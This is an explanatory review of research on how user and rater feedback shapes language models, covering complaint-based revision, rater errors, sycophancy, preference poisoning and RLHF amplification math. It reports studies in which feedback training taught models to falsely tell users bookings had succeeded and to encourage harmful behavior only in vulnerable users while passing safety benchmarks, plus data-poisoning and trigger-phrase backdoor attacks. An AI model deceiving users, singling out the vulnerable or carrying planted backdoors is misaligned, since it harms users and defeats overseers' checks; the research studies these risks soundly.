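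In a further test on planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash was a less accurate judge on problems it couldn't fix without help. This supports the idea that users sometimes supply information the model lacks. It might also explain some of the low WildBench scores, since a language model graded those too. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers and didn't train any models, so their results don't show that models trained on complaints were better than their scores suggested.

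The result on real chats also needs caution, because a model counted an answer as "fixed" if it judged that the answer had addressed the user's complaint. If a user insisted that a true statement was false, a revision that gave in could count as a success. Human checks agreed well with the automatic verdicts on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on real chats (0.24). The results on planted errors are therefore the better evidence, and in those cases the simulated user was right by design.

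Side-by-side votes have a different weakness, since a user in a hurry may click either answer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to estimate how carefully each user votes. The platform shows answers from two different models, A and B, where A is known to be stronger. Their formula for a user's votes is:

P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η · (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a careful user would pick A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always judges carefully. If μ is 0.74, a careful user picks A about 37 times in 50 votes and a random clicker about 25 times. The method doesn't need the text of the answers, only the votes and a good estimate of μ. The estimate matters because a careful user with μ at 0.6 picks A as often as a mostly careless one (η = 0.2) with μ at 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having experts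 label a few dozen examples.

They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 votes each, using a reward model to stand in for careful judgment. They removed the 20% of users who seemed least attentive and trained a model with DPO on the remaining votes. Its win rate over the starting model was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on all the votes. When both answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference, because careful and careless users split their votes in the same way.

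The simulation included only random carelessness, the less worrying kind of error. If model A is both stronger and more flattering, a user who always votes for the more flattering answer looks highly attentive, while an expert who asks unusual questions that B answers better looks careless. Cai and Li assume that A's advantage is the same for every user, and suggest grouping users or accounting for their prompts when it isn't.

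### Thanks for work that failed

The methods described so far learn from one batch of feedback. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied models that learn from their users every night. The models were small, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and every user was simulated. In each run, a model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained at night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp completed 127 runs, lasting from 14 days to a year, to compare judges.

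Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online store where the model had to find and buy a suitable product. The table shows average scores out of 100 on test tasks after 14 days, in an experiment where users reacted plainly to the outcome.

| What decided which attempts became lessons | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
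| The model's own judgment | 27 |
| The model's own judgment, with the user's words | 23 |
| Nothing (no training) | 14 |

Models that judged their own work improved for about a week and then declined, even when they also received the user's words. In year-long runs, self-judging models that received the user's words ended with an average score of 5, while the only model that learned from true outcomes ended at 61.

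Kongsilp then had a separate model make the decision. It read the user's request, words and next move but never saw the work. Training didn't change this reader, so the learning model couldn't influence how it was judged. The reader did fairly well when the simulated users were plain-spoken but badly when they were polite. In one case the model failed to buy a pair of shoes, and the customer replied, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving. The reader gave this reaction the top score, so the failed attempt became a training example. In three of five runs, one to three examples like this one made the model almost stop buying anything after the first night.

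The next version of the reader first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. In a test on recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, down from 15.8%. It also recognized fewer of the plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. A larger reader might not solve the problem, because the 32-billion-parameter model that labeled the training examples misclassified about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions as approval.

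With the stricter reader, four of five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the scores of the runs that learned from true outcomes. By day 60 these four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the true-outcome runs. The small number of lessons is the most obvious possible cause of the decline, but Kongsilp did not test it separately, and some earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer lessons.

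Across 97 of the 14-day runs, a larger share of failures among the lessons closely predicted a lower final score (rank correlation −0.81). This relationship is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces little except failures. Excluding the runs that learned from true outcomes also weakens the correlation to −0.61.

The first night is a cleaner comparison because all the models started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs that used a separate reader, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 0 to 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and its model never learned from anything.

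WebShop's users knew whether they had received the right product. Kongsilp also used τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation in which customers don't know whether the agent has done what they asked, because they can't see the database where it changes bookings and orders. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights and said that everything was perfect, although the agent had failed to complete the task. The reader interpreted these thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures.

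That percentage depends on how often the agent fails. These small models failed most of their tasks, so the reader would have accepted many failures even if thanks had been moderately informative. In a check before training, thanks were quite informative in retail, where the reader accepted 50% of the successful conversations and 6% of the failed ones. In airline service, it accepted 6% of the successful ones and 30% of the failed ones. This reversal is probably partly because some airline tasks require the agent to refuse the request, and customers seldom give warm thanks for a refusal.

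The effect of the lessons on the agent is less certain than their quality. The larger model's score fell from 23% to 4% after 30 days of learning from customers, but it also fell to 13% when the model learned from true outcomes. With three runs for each, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was clear only in airline service, where the model scored 35% after learning from true outcomes and 2% after learning from customers.

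It is unclear how far these results apply to commercial chatbots. WebShop mostly taught the models to complete a purchase, which is a much simpler skill than giving true answers. The runs that learned from true outcomes also lacked the others' retry step, so the judge wasn't the only difference. Whatever the model's size, though, a person who asks a medical or legal question often can't see whether the answer was right, much like the airline customer.

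### Training that finds the users who can be fooled

Kongsilp's customers thanked the agent for failures it hadn't tried to hide. Earlier experiments showed that training on ratings can also teach a model to hide its failures. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, and used KTO to train it repeatedly on ratings from simulated users.

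In one simulation, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users in a therapy-style chat wanted support for harmful behavior such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, up to the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

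At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers then cut the share of these users to 2% and had the rest reward sound advice. The model still learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2%, while treating nearly everyone else properly. It told the two groups apart by background details in the conversation. The problem would barely show in an average over all users.

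Standard tests didn't detect it either. When 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks. Adding safety examples to the training data, even as 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking simulation, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder for a filter to detect as a fault.

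Language models simulated all the users in the study, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The study shows that training on ratings can produce this behavior, but it does not measure how often that happens in products. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 had some of the same features, including harmful encouragement that the tests missed, but OpenAI did not report that the model singled out vulnerable people.

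### False ratings on purpose

Some users may give false ratings deliberately. An ordinary user controls the prompt and the rating but can't write the model's response or edit the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this control is enough to teach a model a falsehood. They mixed simulated ratings from a hostile user with ordinary preference data and trained open models of about seven billion parameters on the mixture, mostly with KTO.

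In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were hostile. One set of these promoted an invented animal. When the researchers offered the trained model a true and a false statement about the animal, it chose the false one 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5%. A rate of 51% is about chance, so at the low end the model had stopped favoring the true statement but did not reliably choose the false one. False financial news led to a higher final rate, 81%, up from 34%.

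The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share of the data. About 100 were enough for a statistically significant effect on the financial questions. When the researchers added 10,000 ordinary examples to those 100, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the hostile ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them. If so, collecting more feedback would do little to weaken a falsehood's effect unless some of it dealt with the same claim.

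The models' general ability hardly changed. On a short version of a standard knowledge test, the model trained on the invented animal scored about 60%, down from 63% before the training. A provider that monitored only such tests would probably miss the attack.

The model mostly did not repeat the falsehoods when it answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them hostile, its answers about the animal and the financial news still reflected what it had learned before. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, 16% of its answers contained the falsehood. Insecure code was the exception. With just 200 hostile examples, 60% of the trained model's solutions switched off certificate verification, the same flaw that earned upvotes on Stack Overflow. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a behaviour the model already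 shows than to replace a fact it has learned.

The effect was far smaller with DPO. The paper reports 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open answers, but doesn't make clear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase. Hillel and colleagues call the effect comparable to KTO's, but the figures suggest that it depends a good deal on the training method.

The experiments assume that a provider trains on the ratings without screening them. Limiting how much one user can contribute, or checking for many ratings of the same claim, might stop such an attack, but the only defense the study tested was adding ordinary data. Cai and Li's attentiveness score would probably miss a user who votes carefully on every subject except one.

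### What changes with access to the training data

An attacker who can edit the preference data itself, such as a dishonest labeling contractor or dataset publisher, can do much more. In a separate test, Hillel and colleagues put the false responses directly into the training data, again as 10% of 2,000 examples. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open answers.

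In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) made the same assumption and compared 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They altered 3% of one dataset to make models mention a chosen brand or political topic, and 5% of another to make answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or truthfulness. Both changes were meant to appear only when a prompt contained a particular phrase, so the models behaved almost normally otherwise.

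On average, the first attack increased mentions of the chosen topic by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family.

The second attack lowered helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but truthfulness scores by only 2 to 20. The smaller drop in truthfulness is mildly reassuring, but a reward model assigned the scores, and it may detect unhelpful answers more easily than false ones.

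Fu and colleagues also varied the share of altered data from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the effect rose roughly in a straight line:

log f = a · r + b

Here r is the share of altered data and f is how often the model mentions the chosen topic. For Llama-3-8B and the carmaker Tesla, a is about 143 and b is about −7.4. The line gives a frequency of roughly 0.3% when 1% of the data is altered, 4% when 3% is altered, and nearly 80% when 5% is altered. Each additional percentage point of altered data multiplies the frequency by about four.

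Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of altered data can change a model substantially, though for this model their curve suggests that the first percent has little effect and that the danger rises steeply after that. Their result doesn't contradict the finding that the number of hostile examples matters more than their share. They altered examples within a fixed dataset, so the number and the share rose together and the experiment can't separate their effects.

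They tested one kind of defense, replacing DPO with other training formulas. The attack lowered Llama-2-7B's average score for helpfulness and harmlessness by 30 points with DPO and by 23 with IPO, a variant designed to reduce overfitting. With rDPO, which is meant to handle wrong labels, the score still fell by 29 points. rDPO treats wrong labels as random flips, but the attacker's labels are all biased in the same direction.

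## What human raters notice and what they miss

Preference labels can train a model to make false claims even when no one has tampered with them. A rater comparing two answers can see at once which is longer, friendlier, neater and more confidently worded. To find out whether either is true, the rater has to pick out the claims, look each one up and decide which sources to trust. Reading both answers might take two minutes. If each answer makes ten factual claims and each claim takes a minute to check, checking them all takes another twenty. Raters paid by the task lose money by checking, and chatbot users who vote for free gain little from it.

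Raters miss many errors when the answers they compare are similar in style. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers used the same model to generate pairs of long answers similar in style and quality, then inserted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one answer of each pair. Excluding ties, three annotators preferred the unaltered answer 76.83% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people did better when a language model helped them check, particularly on objective tasks.

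### How confidence hides errors

The most direct evidence on how much factual errors matter to raters comes from *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), which studied models of that time. The researchers collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the source datasets. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained, such as factual errors, repetition or refusing a reasonable request. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points a text lost for each kind of error.

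Refusals lowered the score the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request also lowered it, but by much less. Raters may have noticed the factual errors and cared little about them, or they may have missed them. The regression can't separate these explanations, because the people who marked the errors were crowdworkers too. If this second group also missed many errors, the regression would underestimate the effect of factual errors. Its members agreed least about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (0.94), which are easy to see.

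An attention check gives another reason to doubt the workers' error marks. Hosking and colleagues mixed in texts that the same model had written for a different request. These texts were irrelevant but no less factual than the others. The researchers told the workers to judge facts regardless of the request, but the workers still marked more factual errors in the irrelevant texts. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression that then influences each separate judgment.

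In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers marked errors as before, and the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each kind of error to estimate the true rates. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and the more assertive the text, the more they missed. They marked more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and claimed less.

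A third group rated how assertive each text sounded, and their ratings correlated with the quality scores at 0.68. Better answers may sound more confident, so the correlation alone doesn't show that confidence raises scores. But texts written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and those written under the cautious instruction scored lowest. This suggests tone has some effect, although the instructions may have changed the content too.

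Hosking and colleagues also found a possible sign that training passes this preference on to models. At the same quality score, Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command, which learned from preference scores in a different way. They call this finding preliminary because the two models' training also differed in other respects.

More recent work finds a similar preference in Anthropic's data, but not in every dataset. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference datasets for features that predict people's choices, without deciding in advance what to look for. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair of answers. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learned to describe each difference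 using about four of 32 features. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much it changes an answer's chance of being chosen when length stays the same.

In Anthropic's data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 14 percentage points. In the Reddit data, answering definitively and without qualification raised that chance by 8 points. But in PRISM, where people discussed contested subjects such as abortion and religion, asserting definite opinions lowered it by 8 points. People seem to want confident answers about practical matters and balanced answers about controversial ones.

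Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so their results provide little evidence about whether raters recognize truth. The results do show a risk to truthfulness. Raters may reasonably dislike an evasive answer when a good one exists, but a model trained on their choices may learn to avoid admitting uncertainty at all.

### A second look at Anthropic's labels

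The board-games mistake described earlier comes from a larger audit of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) first compared the dataset's labels with the verdicts of eight reward models that had scored well on RewardBench. All eight agreed with the label on 37% of the pairs, only one to three agreed on 19%, and none agreed on 7%. The labels had little or no support on 39% of pairs about harmlessness, compared with 21% of pairs about helpfulness.

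Reward models have their own biases, so the researchers also had people judge a sample. The sample had 160 pairs, 40 from each of four levels of agreement, and three members of their lab judged every pair again. They could answer that both responses were good or both were bad, and they wrote down their reasons. Like the original crowdworkers, they decided for themselves what counted as helpful or harmless.

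By majority vote, the annotators preferred the rejected response in about a quarter of the pairs and called both responses bad in another quarter. The first figure is probably too high for the whole dataset, because disputed pairs make up a far larger share of the sample. The researchers used the annotators' notes to identify six causes of unreliable labels. The table shows how common each cause was in three groups of problem pairs.

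| Cause | All eight models and most annotators opposed the label | Both responses bad | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake by the rater | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

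When every reward model and most annotators disagreed with the label, the label was usually a plain mistake. For example, one user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggested talking with the dog to find out what it needed, and the rejected one suggested a bed, a pillow and toys. The percentages in that column are based on at most 40 pairs, so they are rough.

In one of the pairs where both responses were bad, a user wanted to rob a neighbor's house, and both responses helped plan the burglary. The rater may have thought the chosen response was only slightly less harmful.

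The table has no row for raters who preferred a false answer to a true one. Such cases may be rare in HH-RLHF, but the audit wasn't well suited to finding them, because its annotators, like the original raters, judged helpfulness and harmlessness rather than checking facts. In one of the published examples, a user who had moved to a new city asked how to meet people, and the rejected response wrongly credited the sociologist Mark Granovetter's book *Getting a Job* to Michael Norton. The researchers used this pair to illustrate different thresholds for helpfulness and didn't mention the error in their note on it.

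### Ratings without a preference

The audit treats most disagreement as a difference between people who each know what they prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some raters have no preference to report. They draw on 1960s survey research in which people asked the same political question twice, months apart, often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such a response a non-attitude.

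In this account, a genuine preference stays much the same when the question is repeated later or reworded, while a non-attitude varies because the person has no underlying preference. Constructed preferences fall between the two. People form them on the spot from whatever stands out. They contain some information about what a person values, but they can change with the wording.

Researchers can test this with PRISM because some of its annotators rated the same exchange more than once on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as apparent misunderstandings of the task and one as a real but unsettled view. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help. Another gave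 scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The researchers sorted the cases largely by content. If an exchange offered nothing to have an opinion about, they called the inconsistency a non-attitude. Their judgment therefore affected the split between the first two groups but not the inconsistency itself.

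They found similar swings in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. One person gave 100 points to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Among 281 pairs of ratings on requests that a single researcher had judged equivalent, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. These ratings cover only three pairs of requests.

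To see whether this affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms annotator an inconsistency score. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they vary across a random selection of that person's ratings. They ranked the annotators by this score and repeatedly drew groups of five, since real projects often have few raters per item. Removing the less consistent half switched the majority verdict between harmful and harmless on 18.6% of the requests.

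This is a large effect, but it comes from removing half the annotators rather than a few careless ones. Some verdicts would also change by chance with groups of only five. According to an appendix, the verdict changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent half voted and for 11 when only the less consistent half did, so splitting the annotators may account for part of the effect.

The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, either. The more consistent annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, but requests on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness. By this measure, a person who gives 10 points to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for methods looks less consistent than a person who gives both 95. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

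They didn't test judgments of truth, but they expect non-attitudes wherever an annotator has no basis for judging quality. A rater choosing between two answers about an unfamiliar drug has no such basis, yet the dataset records that choice the same way it would record a pharmacist's.

### Do raters reward flattery?

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* reports that Sharma and colleagues examined existing preference data and found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match a user's views. This suggests that models learn sycophancy from raters who like flattery, though people who prefer an answer that agrees with them may be right, and agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophancy.

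Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases in a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They sampled comparisons from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a newer dataset in which annotators from five countries choose among four responses. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, identified the claims in each user's message and gave them labels such as valid, invalid or contested. It then scored each response from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly endorses the claim) and flagged responses that failed to challenge a claim when they should have.

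The main measure is a margin, the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less | Margin | Margin for unwarranted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | +2.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | +2.0% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | +0.1% |

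These results weaken the simple explanation. The margins are modest, and almost zero in Community Alignment. They are often largest where agreement is appropriate. When users made valid factual claims, the margin was about 14% in both HH-RLHF and Arena. Some of the apparent preference for flattery is also a reasonable dislike of false corrections. In Arena, preferred responses were 4.1 percentage points less likely than the alternatives to challenge a valid claim, and in HH-RLHF they were 2.5 points less likely.

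Raters' preferences also depend on who they are and what they are judging. On invalid claims about moral or personal matters, such as a user's defense of a bad decision, the margin in favor of replies that sided with the user was +23.4% in Arena, +3.4% in HH-RLHF and -2.3% in Community Alignment. Arena voters judge replies to their own messages. HH-RLHF workers also wrote their own messages, but as paid participants playing the part of a user. Within Arena, the margin on invalid claims was -3.5% when users signaled that they were open to disagreement.

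Community Alignment's responses seldom differed in how far they agreed with the user, so its small margin doesn't necessarily mean that its annotators resist flattery. According to Movva and colleagues, all four responses to a prompt came from the same model, which was prompted to express diverse values. With ties excluded for a fairer comparison, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The datasets still differ, but by less than the margins suggest.

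The figures for unwarranted agreement are small mainly because both responses in a pair usually had the same flag. When only one response wrongly agreed with the user, it won about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. These win rates would be well below 50% if raters reliably noticed and penalized such agreement. The labels therefore do little to reward flattery, but they also provide almost no training signal for correcting users.

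A model trained on data that mostly rewards warranted agreement may still learn that agreement in general earns reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train any models on the labels they audited. Training can also amplify a small bias in the labels, as a theorem in the next section shows.

The measurements depend on the LLM judge. In one check, it matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 92% of 299 responses. Repeating the analysis with two other judges left every margin positive. But the three judges often disagreed about which response in a pair was more agreeable (kappa between 0.29 and 0.41), so the overall direction is more certain than the figures for narrow categories of claims.

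### Votes against refusals

Raters' preferences can conflict with safety more sharply than with truth. Movva and colleagues found that in Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature. The strongest examples of this feature were proper refusals of toxic requests, rather than refusals of harmless ones. Voters overwhelmingly chose the other response, which often contained unsafe content.

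*EvalTree* (2025) reports a similar pattern using a different method, an automatic filter that checked Arena responses for toxic content. In pairs with one toxic and one non-toxic response, the toxic one won 50.89% of the time and the non-toxic one only 28%; the rest were ties. The filter doesn't measure how dangerous a response is, so the toxic ones probably range from crude jokes to serious harm.

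Among the paid raters of HH-RLHF, by contrast, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. Developers often mix several preference datasets, and a model trained on both of these datasets would receive contradictory feedback about the same kind of request.

Movva and colleagues tested how much the Arena votes matter by training a small reward model, based on Llama-3.2-3B, on them. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, it was right 8.9% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had learned to favor unsafe answers. They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and its accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

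The same votes also rank models on Arena's public leaderboard. After a similar correction, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 rating points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, so part of its earlier deficit came from refusing requests.

When the researchers swapped these labels, they overruled the voters rather than correcting mistakes, because the voters probably did prefer the unsafe answers. That seems right for a model meant for the public, but it is a decision about how the model should behave. Researchers also have to choose the pairs carefully, because swapping labels where voters rejected a needless refusal would teach the model to refuse too much.

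### Raters who use AI or stop trying

All these studies assume that people made the judgments recorded under their names. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September, reports that some contractors used AI instead. Contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's responses told Cox that companies had dismissed people for this. One said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and showed what appeared to be a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

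An internal document tells the contractors who review others' work not to use AI, even for grammar or translation. It also tells them not to rely on AI detectors, which it calls unreliable. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and work finished very quickly. The first two signs can reveal AI use in a written critique, but not in a choice between two responses, which has no text to inspect. The dismissals may therefore be better evidence about AI use in written feedback than in preference labels, where it is harder to notice.

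When a rater copies a chatbot's verdict, the dataset records an LLM's judgment as a human's. Raters who use the same chatbot will tend to share its errors, and their agreement will look like a sign of quality. Copying also loses whatever made the person worth hiring, such as knowledge the chatbot lacks.

Some raters don't try to choose well. A contractor who had worked on models for several companies told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response, and doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters. It is more plausible that random choices make little difference than that deliberately bad ones do. These accounts come from a handful of anonymous people, so they show that such behavior happens but not how common it is.

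Working conditions might also affect raters who do their best. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that long periods of stressful or distressing work change what raters reward, for example by making them favor responses that offer immediate emotional validation. Raters working under the same conditions could change in the same way, and checks of agreement among them would miss it. This is still a hypothesis, and testing it would require records of raters' workload and earlier tasks, which public datasets rarely include.

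## How errors in the data become errors in the model

Random mistakes in preference labels weaken what a model learns about truth, but mistakes that raters share can reverse it. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose careful raters would pick answer A over answer B with probability p, and chance then flips a share e of the labels. The share of labels in favor of A becomes:

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

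The term (1 − e)p counts the votes for A that survive, and e(1 − p) counts the votes for B that chance turned into votes for A. Subtracting one half from both sides gives:

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

If fewer than half of the labels are flipped at random, the answer that most careful raters prefer keeps its majority, though a smaller one. For example, if 80% of careful raters prefer a true answer and 40% of the labels are flipped, 56% of the labels still favor the true answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' reward scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is the share of labels that favor the first answer. The flips therefore shrink the reward gap from 1.39 to 0.24 but don't change its sign.

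Now suppose no labels flip by chance, but only 30% of raters check facts. Those raters always choose the true answer, while 80% of the others prefer a confident falsehood. The falsehood wins 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of comparisons. The reward gap is again 0.24, but now the falsehood has the higher reward.

Someone who sees only the labels cannot distinguish these two datasets. In both, the favored answer gets a majority about 87% of the time with 100 labels and more than 99.9% of the time with 1,000. Collecting more labels therefore makes the majority more likely to favor the true answer in the dataset with random flips and the falsehood in the other.

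If 40% of raters check facts, the falsehood wins 48% of comparisons and the gap becomes −0.08. The two answers win equally often when 37.5% of raters check, so a modest increase from just below that share changes which answer training favors.

Few datasets have hundreds of labels on one pair. A reward model instead pools labels from similar pairs, so the arithmetic applies to a kind of pair, such as confident falsehoods against cautious truths. Pooling can also make random errors more harmful than the formula suggests, because raters make more random errors when judging some qualities than others.

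Suppose careful raters prefer true answers to false ones 90% of the time when both are equally friendly (a reward gap of 2.20 in log-odds), and friendly answers to cold ones 70% of the time when both are equally true (a gap of 0.85). Suppose also that 35% of labels flip at random when raters judge truth, because it is hard to check, and none flip when they judge friendliness. The gap for truth falls to 0.49, while the gap for friendliness stays at 0.85. These random errors are enough to make a reward model that adds the two together score a friendly false answer above a cold true one.

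### How training enlarges a small gap

A reward gap of 0.24 sounds harmless, but training can turn it into a large change in behavior. The penalized RLHF problem has an exact solution, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by an exponential of its reward:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(k · r(x, y)) / Z

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and π₀ and π are its probabilities before and after training. The number k measures optimization pressure and is the reciprocal of β in the DPO formula, so a larger k moves the model further from its starting point. Z is the average of e^(k · r) over the starting model's responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

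Suppose the model initially gives the falsehood 30% of the time and the true answer 70%. With k = 5 and a gap of 0.24, the falsehood's weight grows by a factor of about 3.3. The ratio of false to true answers goes from 30:70 to about 100:70, so the model now gives the falsehood 59% of the time. If 40% of raters check facts, the same pressure lowers the falsehood's share to 22%. The table shows its share at other pressures, and the last column covers the dataset in which 40% of labels flip at random.

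| Optimization pressure (k) | 30% of raters check | 40% of raters check | Random flips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 35% | 28% | 25% |
| 5 | 59% | 22% | 11% |
| 10 | 83% | 16% | 4% |
| 20 | 98% | 8% | 0.3% |

These pressures are not unusual. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) used the recommended settings of open-source tools, with β at 0.1 for DPO (k = 10) and 0.05 for RLHF (k = 20). Real training stops short of the exact solution, so the table shows the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

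Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this result. Let g measure any behavior, for example by being 1 when a response endorses a user's false belief and 0 when it doesn't. Then:

average of g after training − average of g before training = Cov(g, e^(k · r)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's responses to the prompt. Since Z is always positive, training increases a behavior exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that responses that show the behavior tend to have a higher exponentiated reward than the rest.

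For a behavior that a response either shows or doesn't, the change equals s(1 − s)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where s is the initial share of responses that show the behavior, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(k · r) for responses with and without it. In the example with k = 5, this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (3.34 − 1) / 1.70 = 0.29, which is the rise from 30% to 59%.

If the starting model almost never endorses the false belief, s(1 − s) is close to zero. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe from amplification, but this holds only under limited pressure. With the same reward gap, a falsehood that starts at 1% reaches about 3% at k = 5, but 56% at k = 20.

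Whether a behavior becomes more or less common can also depend on the pressure, k. When k is small, only the average rewards matter. As k grows, the exponential gives more weight to the few responses with the highest scores. Suppose every response that agrees with the user scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Agreement has the higher average, so it becomes more common at k = 0.5. At k = 2, the few high-scoring corrections outweigh everything else, and agreement becomes rarer. Similarly, falsehoods can become rarer under light pressure but more common under strong pressure if a few very persuasive ones score far above all other responses. A test under light pressure may therefore be misleading about the effects of stronger training.

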